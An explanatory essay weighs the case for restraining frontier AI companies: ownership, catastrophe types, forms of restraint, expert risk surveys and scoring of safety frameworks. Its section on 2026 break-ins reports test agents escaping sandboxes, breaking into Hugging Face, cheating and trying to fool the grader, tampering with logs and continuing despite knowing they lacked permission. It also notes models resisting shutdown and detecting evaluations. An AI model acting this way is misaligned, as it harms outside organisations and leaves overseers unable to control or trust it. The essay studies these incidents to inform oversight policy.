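# Restraining AI companies to prevent catastrophe: the case, the proposals and the objections

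## What AI companies build, what is feared and who can stop it now

A small number of companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they largely decide for themselves whether those systems are safe enough to build, use and sell. Critics, including some of the companies' own employees, think this could end in catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or worse. They want someone else to have a say, and their proposals range from a requirement to publish safety plans to a ban on building AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

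The systems at issue are general-purpose models, which can write, program, analyse images and do many other tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarises the evidence on these models, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them.

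### The companies and their owners

The United States has five main frontier developers.

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a for-profit company under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff, former staff and other investors held the rest.
- Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has traded on the Nasdaq exchange since November 2026. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes, while a separate body of trustees elects most of the board, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explained.
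- Google, which makes Gemini, belongs to the listed company Alphabet. Alphabet's founders have 52.9% of the votes, by the count in Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, is also a listed company, and its founder's side holds 60.8% of the votes.
- xAI, the maker of Grok, is part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk had 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before it listed in 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

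Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, compete with these five, so a limit on American firms alone would not cover every competitor.

### From training to withdrawal

A model starts as a huge set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In pre-training, software runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and nudges the numbers to improve its predictions. Then, in post-training, developers refine the model for particular tasks, train it to follow instructions and try to make it refuse dangerous requests. Developers now seek a growing share of their improvements from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the review by Bengio and colleagues.

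Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, but a company knows roughly how much compute a planned run will use. That makes compute an attractive place to set a legal limit. It is also a crude one, and it gets cruder as more of the improvement comes after pre-training.

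An AI company's executives decide whether to start a training run and whether to halt it partway. Scribner (2026) reported in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused development over safety concerns and resumed it after adding safeguards. A supplier could also, in principle, slow a company's training by withholding machines. Anthropic gets computing from SpaceX, a direct rival, under a contract that Axios put at $1.25 billion a month. No federal law requires a company to get permission before it trains a model.

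Internal use comes next. Staff test the new model, often before the public knows it exists, and use it on the company's own code and experiments. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, would begin at this stage if it happens, out of public view. Internal use can also do harm directly. In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into another company's systems during tests. Companies try to contain such systems by restricting their access to files and the internet, or by requiring a person to approve certain actions. Anthropic concedes, in a passage that Scribner quoted, that more capable models are "better at finding unexpected paths to a goal". These containment measures restrict only the model, not the company. Outsiders have almost no power to intervene at this stage, and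 often do not know that there is anything to intervene in.

A company can release a model by keeping it on machines it owns or rents and selling access, or by publishing the weights (the finished parameters) so that anyone can download and run a copy. Executives usually make the decision. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the nonprofit can also halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. Delaware's attorney general secured that commitment in 2025, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The White House has a voluntary review scheme that can give the federal government up to 30 days of early access to a new model.

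The last point is withdrawal, where the US government has shown that it can move fast. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched two models named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company received an export-control directive, which it describes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models. To be sure of complying, the company switched both off for every customer. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The company said that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July without explaining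 them.

So a government can already stop a model within hours. But in this case it used a power over exports, after the models were on sale, and it succeeded because Anthropic still had sole control of them. Nobody can recall published weights once people have copied them. Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards, and their misuse is harder to prevent and trace, according to a summary of the international review by IISD, a sustainable-development institute.

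### Three kinds of catastrophe

Misuse means people using AI to cause mass harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or attacking the computers behind a power grid. The model does what its user wants, so the danger comes from the user's aims. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* lists biological weapons and cyberattacks among the reviewers' increasing concerns. The obvious defences are meant to keep dangerous abilities from such users by training models to refuse harmful requests, screening customers or guarding the model weights against theft.

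Those defences do little about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The model does something that none of its users wanted, even though they all mean well. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, is hard because developers do not write a model's goals down line by line. They reward some behaviour and discourage the rest, and a model that behaves well in tests may still behave badly in conditions that the tests left out. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, since people might be unable to check its work or win a contest with it. (The US administration also uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI of every kind.) Anthropic itself warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its stock-market filing, as Lichtenberg noted.

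AI could lead to an extreme concentration of power even if no criminal used it and the systems followed their operators' instructions. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government, company or single leader with AI systems that did those jobs reliably would need far fewer people, and might become impossible to remove. Perfect alignment would increase this danger if the systems were aligned with the wrong person.

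A policy that reduces one of the three feared dangers can increase another. Publishing a model's weights spreads power more widely but also makes the model available to anyone who wants to misuse it. Merging all frontier work into one government project would end the commercial race, which might lower the chance of losing control, but it would give one group of officials extraordinary power. Someone who asks whether a restraint "makes AI safer" has to specify which danger they mean.

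### Who decides and who answers for it

An organisation can have plenty of governance, which concerns who decides, but little accountability, which concerns who must explain a decision and bear its consequences. OpenAI's nonprofit has the formal power to appoint and remove the company's directors, but Transformer pointed out that the two boards had virtually the same members, so the people entitled to demand an explanation are largely the people who would have to give it. At Alphabet, a 2026 shareholder proposal would have made the board's audit committee officially responsible for overseeing AI. It won 3.7% of the vote, Glass Lewis reported, though some investors may have opposed it because they think audit committees already have too much to do. Governments can also lack accountability. In June 2026, the Commerce Department decided what would happen to two models without giving the company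 specific reasons.

For now, AI companies make most of the decisions about their models themselves, and few laws constrain them. Many have published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Much of what these frameworks contain is a voluntary commitment, meaning that no law requires the company to keep it. The United States has no mandatory national framework for AI companies, as Scribner reported, although California and some other states have passed laws on frontier developers and the European Union has its AI Act. According to IISD, only a few regulatory regimes worldwide have begun to turn risk-management practices into legal requirements.

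### Forms of restraint, from weakest to strongest

1. Disclosure. The company must publish its safety framework, report serious incidents or reveal test results. It remains free to do whatever it discloses.
2. Outside testing. Independent assessors examine a model or the company's safety practices. An embedded evaluator goes further, with continuing, employee-like access inside the company.
3. Licensing. The company needs a regulator's permission before it trains or releases a model above some level, and the regulator can refuse.
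4. Liability. The company pays for the harm its models do. Nobody forbids anything in advance, and the prospect of the bill is supposed to induce care.
5. Changes of ownership or control. Votes, board seats or the whole company pass to people with different duties, such as trustees, a nonprofit or the state.
6. Pacing. Companies or governments deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. OpenAI and Anthropic backed a call in July 2026 for governments to set up a coordinated framework of this kind.
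7. A pause. Training above some level stops for a time, as an open letter demanded in 2023.
8. A ban. The law prohibits a kind of AI, usually superintelligence, with no fixed end, though it may name conditions for lifting the prohibition.

The ranking is roughly by how much of the decision each measure usually takes away from the company, and the details of a measure can change its place. A licensing office that refused every application would in effect impose a ban, and unlimited liability might stop a project sooner than a loose agreement on pacing if the company could not buy insurance. Liability also works differently from the measures ranked next to it because courts apply it after the damage, which is a serious weakness if a catastrophe leaves no functioning court or no solvent defendant. Most of the measures can be either promised by companies or required by law, and a promised pause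 may restrain a company less than an enforced duty to disclose.

People who share a fear still choose different items from this list. Two researchers may both think that superintelligence could escape human control. If one believes that no available test could show such a system to be safe, that researcher will see outside testing as false comfort and a ban as the minimum. The other may believe that alignment research needs access to the most capable models, and so prefer pacing, with testing along the way. Licensing gives officials a veto, which appeals to people who distrust the companies but alarms those who expect regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules to serve itself. Scribner described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone gains if all slow down, but a company that slows down alone may fall behind, and the same holds for the United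 States and China. Someone who takes that danger seriously may strongly want a pause and still oppose one that binds only a single company or country.

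## Deciding whether the danger justifies restraint

The argument for restraining frontier developers has four premises:

1. AI capabilities are rising fast.
2. Alignment is an unsolved problem, so nobody can guarantee that a more capable system will do what its developers intend.
3. Some failures would be irreversible.
4. Most of the harm would fall on people outside the companies.

Anyone who accepts all this has a reason not to leave the decision to a company. Its owners would collect the profits from taking the risk while the public bore most of the losses, and a disaster might leave no chance to correct the mistake. But this doesn't justify a policy unless some restraint would reduce the danger enough to outweigh the harm it does, and many people who agree about the danger disagree about whether such a restraint exists.

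### Rising capabilities and unsolved alignment

The complexity of the tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every few months, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, which covers the first report of a United Nations panel of 40 scientists. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks whose answers a program can check. Much real work has no such answers, so this doesn't mean that a model could replace an employee for 27 hours.

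In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), dated a sharp acceleration to the summer of 2026 and attributed it mainly to the beginnings of recursive self-improvement.

Some of the evidence that alignment is unsolved comes from people working on it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) records that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The news outlet Rudaw reported that the UN panel found no scientific guarantee that AI will stay under human control, and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. But the lack of a plan for superintelligence does not show that present models are dangerous, and the best evidence about present models comes from a series of break-ins.

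### The break-ins of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing models that it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that mostly had no internet access and no way to communicate with one another. The agents got around both restrictions and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates.

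| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal software service. |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission. In late May, an internal team sees both the messages and the forbidden access. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the service, and security staff open an incident. |
| 8 July | Staff have rebuilt the service, which wipes the messages. The agents regain internet access and set up a new message board. |
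| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials and break into the company's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion. |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, which gain administrator access to one of its research clusters the same day. |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, tells the company and makes its involvement public. |

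The alert that exposed the agents came 54 days after the first forbidden internet access. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own models were behind it. Somebody at OpenAI had seen warning signs in May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand what those signs meant.

The damage was small. The agents obtained limited private data and some credentials, and copied private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

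The agents did this to cheat on a test. OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability, with weaker safeguards than it applies to released products. The test was extremely hard. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating but believed the grader would reject it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face in search of something better. They were wrong about the grader, and the effort did not improve their scores. Some noted in their written reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

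METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators also found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, rather than one or two as had been assumed, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

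OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues reported that the company found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic published its conclusions in September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

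Meta and Google have confirmed intrusions too. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. METR has documented dozens more cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents acting against what their developers or users intended, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These counts are probably too low. Anthropic found its cases only when it searched for them, so a company that reports none may not have searched.

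The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the OpenAI case in its first thematic brief, published on 21 September. Researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

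In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the UN panel's brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelines the familiar remedy of corporate liability. OpenAI's account gives them plenty of support, because the company chose to weaken the safeguards and its staff missed the warning signs. But careless network security does not explain why agents carried on after noting that they probably lacked permission. Corporate failure and misalignment both seem to me to be correct but incomplete explanations, and both support restraint.

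If the company was at fault, that is a reason to restrain it, and the remaining disagreement is over whether liability or closer technical scrutiny would work better.

### Harm that nobody can reverse

OpenAI and Hugging Face recovered from the July incident, although the agents defeated OpenAI's first repair almost immediately. The third premise concerns larger failures, and the case for it has to rest on reasoning because there has been no AI catastrophe to study. People have usually made technology safe through trial and error. For example, investigators study a plane crash and engineers change the next plane. This method works only if people survive the failure and can still change things. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that people control an irreversible decision only if they can stop it beforehand.

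Amodei worries about an intermediate case, in which a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, within 6 to 12 months of September 2026. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one executive's forecast, and even a disaster of that size might be reversible at great expense. Sceptics can fairly ask how it would lead to a permanent loss of control. Restraint can also do irreversible harm, because some people would die of diseases that faster AI development might have helped to cure.

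### What 272 experts estimated

The largest recent attempt to quantify these dangers is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed its three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity only of those they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and human rights.

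They made estimates for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. The estimate for this scenario is conditional on that assumption, and any government that has since added such measures has departed from the scenario. In the other scenario, organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

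Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for the centralisation of power. With pragmatic efforts, the estimates fell to 12% for the first two and 11% for centralisation. The estimate for competitive dynamics, meaning a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems, fell from 16.6% to 7%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains that these percentages shouldn't be added together, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

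A 40% figure for governance failure needs particular care because it is one anonymous expert's estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues reproduced it among sample comments. The expert reasoned that weak governance causes other harms, such as racing and unsafe deployment. The panel as a whole put governance failure and competitive dynamics at 14% to 17%.

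The study also bears on the fourth premise, about who suffers the harm. For nearly all the risks, the experts rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable, and general-purpose AI developers as moderately to highly vulnerable. They gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for addressing the risks. One participant argued that developers keep the profits while society bears the harms. Executives would die in an extinction too, but in weighing the risk against their own gains they would have counted only their own minute share of the total loss. In aviation and medicine too, the people responsible for managing risks are normally not the ones most vulnerable to them. Saeri and colleagues point out that mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give the responsible parties in those fields a reason to take care, whereas comparable mechanisms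 for AI are new or absent.

The percentages are averages of beliefs, and discussion between rounds adds arguments but no new observations. The experts continued to disagree sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and only 20% of those invited through the researchers' database and by referral took part. Domain experts also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, where the threshold for catastrophe was around 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which countermeasures would work, so their results cannot justify any particular law.

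Individual estimates are even harder to assess. In September 2026, Hubinger wrote of AI killing all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as Scribner reported. The Delphi result is a similar number, but it also covers far less severe events, since the study would count a $100 billion loss with no deaths as catastrophic. A closer comparison is a forecasting tournament, published in 2023, whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI at roughly 3% this century. Hubinger's number is more than three times as high for a much shorter period. He has seen far more capable models than those forecasters had, but he did not derive his number from a method others could check.

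The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past cases to count, no accepted theory to calculate from, and no forecasters with a record of successfully predicting such events. This is a strong objection to treating any estimate as a measurement, whether it is 10% or 0.01%.

### The sceptics' case

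In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. An invention has to become a useful product, and then organisations have to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this gives people time to notice problems and respond. They doubt that anyone would hand high-stakes decisions to a system that had not proved reliable on smaller ones. They prefer ordinary safety engineering and resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

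The break-ins support part of this. The damage was modest, and any security consultant would recognise many of the failures. But slow adoption protects people only from harms that come through adoption. The OpenAI model that drove the attack was an internal research model that nobody had adopted, and it still reached another company's systems. Slow institutions can also increase the harm by taking longer to repair their defences.

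In November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect rapid improvement to continue and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They still expect human and organisational change to determine the speed of AI's effects, and they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They propose institutional reform and resilience, which they call the most neglected defence.

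Someone who wants institutional reform can support incident reporting and outside investigation without believing that superintelligence is coming. The remaining dispute is over failures that cannot be reversed. Backup systems and quick repairs protect well against a thousand separate cyberattacks, but they are much less useful after a permanent loss of control. Sceptics answer that nobody has shown such a failure to be likely, and the incidents so far do not settle whether it is.

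A different objection is that talk of extinction is advertising. After the 2023 open letter called for a pause, the journalist Jason Walsh, in *The call for an AI halt disguises the real problems with tech*, wrote that claims of dangerous power sounded "more like advertising than a warning". He thought they distracted from the technology industry's growing power and from harms such as the careless use of software to filter job applications.

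The companies do have an interest in seeming powerful. Amodei published his warning two months before Anthropic's shares began trading, and saying that a product might take over the internet makes it sound impressive. But a claim can be true whatever the speaker's motive. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI admitted any involvement, and outside investigators found a larger attack than people had assumed. Walsh also described AI's progress as "glacial", which is now out of date. Not all the warnings come from people with something to sell. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over what he saw as a reckless race, and only nine participants in the Delphi study reported working for a frontier AI company.

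The worry about distraction has more substance, since legislators have limited time. One Delphi participant pointed to biased systems that already influence court risk assessments and organ allocation. A government could pass a law on superintelligence and leave people harmed by those systems with no remedy. But the two sets of concerns overlap more than Walsh allowed. When Saeri and colleagues asked all their experts to name their three greatest concerns, 23.5% chose the centralisation of power, which was Walsh's own main worry. Only the category of weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

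### Deciding without an agreed probability

A decision-maker does not need the exact probability of a catastrophe. It is enough to know whether the probability is above the level at which a given restraint becomes worthwhile. On a simple calculation of expected costs and benefits, that happens when

p > C / (r × L)

where p is the chance of catastrophe without the restraint, C is what the restraint costs, r is the share of the risk that it removes and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. Suppose that a reporting rule costs $100 million and removes 2% of the risk of a $100 billion disaster. It is worth having if p is above 5%. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the threshold drops to 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why two people can disagree tenfold about the danger and still support the same cheap measure.

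The formula is less helpful with extinction, because if the loss is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify any restraint, however oppressive. The calculation then depends almost entirely on r, which could be negative, because a badly designed restraint might hand the lead to a less careful developer or give one government too much power. Supporters of a drastic measure therefore have to show that it would work, as well as that the danger is high.

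Many other industries use a rule of tolerability, which requires safety measures when a risk is high enough, even if its exact size is uncertain. Saeri and colleagues note that many such frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Even if their experts exaggerated tenfold, there would still be about a 2% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030. Few governments would let a chemical company decide alone whether to run a risk like that.

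The case for outside scrutiny is already strong after the events of 2026. Several leading companies let models into other people's systems, OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing, and Anthropic found its own cases only by searching old records. People who blame corporate carelessness and people who fear superintelligence both have reason to want prompt incident reports and investigators the company does not control.

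Supporting a pause or a ban requires the stronger beliefs that an irreversible failure is a serious possibility within the period in question and that weaker measures would probably not prevent it. People who are unsure can decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. For example, Amodei's forecast ends in September 2027, and evaluators could check before then whether agents are gaining the abilities he described and whether companies are catching unauthorised behaviour in hours or still taking weeks.

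## Checking whether companies keep their safety promises

Most leading AI companies have promised to hold back a model they cannot make safe. Some of these promises are in the companies' own safety frameworks, and others are in joint pledges to governments. If the public could rely on them, it would have much less reason to restrain the companies by law. Outsiders can check a promise only if its wording is firm enough that the company could break it and they can see what the company does.

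### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. Suppose a company fears that one of its models could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It decides in advance how capable a model would have to be to pose that danger, then tests each new model against this threshold. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must have safeguards of a certain strength, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security that stops thieves from copying the weights. If the safeguards are too weak, the company stops developing or releasing the model until it has better ones.

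Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They found that the companies kept a good deal of discretion at every step.

Companies first choose which dangers to track. Most choose two to four, usually from among cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and few explain what they leave out. Cohere, a smaller developer, excluded nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considered the research on them immature. No company committed to a process for discovering kinds of danger that nobody had listed yet.

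A company then has to say how much ability is too much. Most thresholds are phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (help to an attacker), with no indication of how much help is meaningful. OpenAI set a more exact threshold for self-improvement, which was a full generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But none of the 12 companies said what probability of disaster it would accept. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or badly injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. It didn't say in its framework whether it would tolerate a 1% chance of such harm or only a 0.001% chance, though the two call for very different precautions.

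Testing leaves room for judgment too, because a test reveals only the abilities that the testers manage to draw out. A company that makes little effort to do so can honestly report that its model is below the threshold. Only Anthropic said how often it would test in terms of both time and growth in compute, and seven of the 12 companies said almost nothing about frequency. Recent models can also distort the results by detecting an evaluation and adjusting their behaviour, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. A company could therefore publish every test result and still not know what its model would do outside the test.

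The rules on safeguards are less detailed for more dangerous models. Anthropic described its security measures for the second of its safety levels under six headings, but for the third it gave only the results it hoped to achieve. OpenAI likewise gave details for models of "High" capability but not for "Critical" ones. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Measures against loss of control scored lowest of all, with a median of 6%.

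Finally, the company has to decide whether to stop. Stelling and colleagues gave the four best companies on this point only 50% each. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its critical threshold, and Anthropic committed to pause the training of more capable models. Meta said it would stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger already available elsewhere might not count. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

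OpenAI and Anthropic had also left themselves able to relax their commitments, because both could judge their safeguards against what their rivals were doing. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already built the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection, it would be adding little to the risk and might then lower its own requirements.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to President Biden's White House, and nine more companies joined them over the following year. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights from theft and reporting publicly on what the models could do. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. More than three years later, the United States still has no mandatory national framework.

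Companies made their next round of promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. According to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, they agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds, and stop development if they could not make a model safe. They also agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would do this. This last promise is the easiest to check because anyone can see whether a framework has been published. The 12 companies in the SaferAI study had kept it. Six other signatories had not, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had never signed the commitments.

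President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI) on 29 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed in 2023, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the accord's four layers of control:

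1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

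The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed but called it only "a start". Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, pointed out that the signatories were already following several of its practices, so it involved less change than it might seem to. Deutscher added that the existing controls do not always work, as the Hugging Face attack had shown.

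The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced some after its AI task force met the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
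| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check that the company is keeping to the accord |

None of these deadlines had arrived when Stan's article appeared on 6 December, so there was no compliance to report. Amodei says that Anthropic has already begun outside assessment by working with embedded evaluators, though this is the company's own account.

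Meeting the deadlines would also be limited evidence that a company is keeping its safety promises. A company can meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, before the auditor has examined anything, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Under the White House's wording, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "will aim to" have the board committee meet. A published audit that found something wrong, followed by evidence that the company had fixed it, would be a stronger sign of compliance.

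Rost borrows a useful test of accountability from political theory. Somebody must be able to observe what the company does, and a competent body must be able to demand an explanation and impose consequences. Under the accord, auditors could observe the company and a board committee could demand explanations. The public would have to rely on the company's own directors to impose consequences, or on the company being embarrassed.

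Outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept a voluntary agreement if they cannot see its terms. The federal government's voluntary scheme for early access to new models rests on an executive order of 2 June 2026, but the framework behind it was confidential. In September, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to release the framework.

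### Scoring the documents

Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). A commitment worded as "we will" earned more than one worded as "we may consider". They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted categories. The table shows the five main American developers, the company with the lowest score and the results for all 12.

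| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
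| Best practice combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Anthropic's overall score is the average of its four category scores:

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34.25

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes entirely from the governance category, which covers matters such as who makes decisions and who audits them. Without it, OpenAI would average about 33% and Anthropic 29%. The order of the top two therefore depends on how much weight governance gets, and the one-point gap between them means very little. The gap between either company and Cohere means much more.

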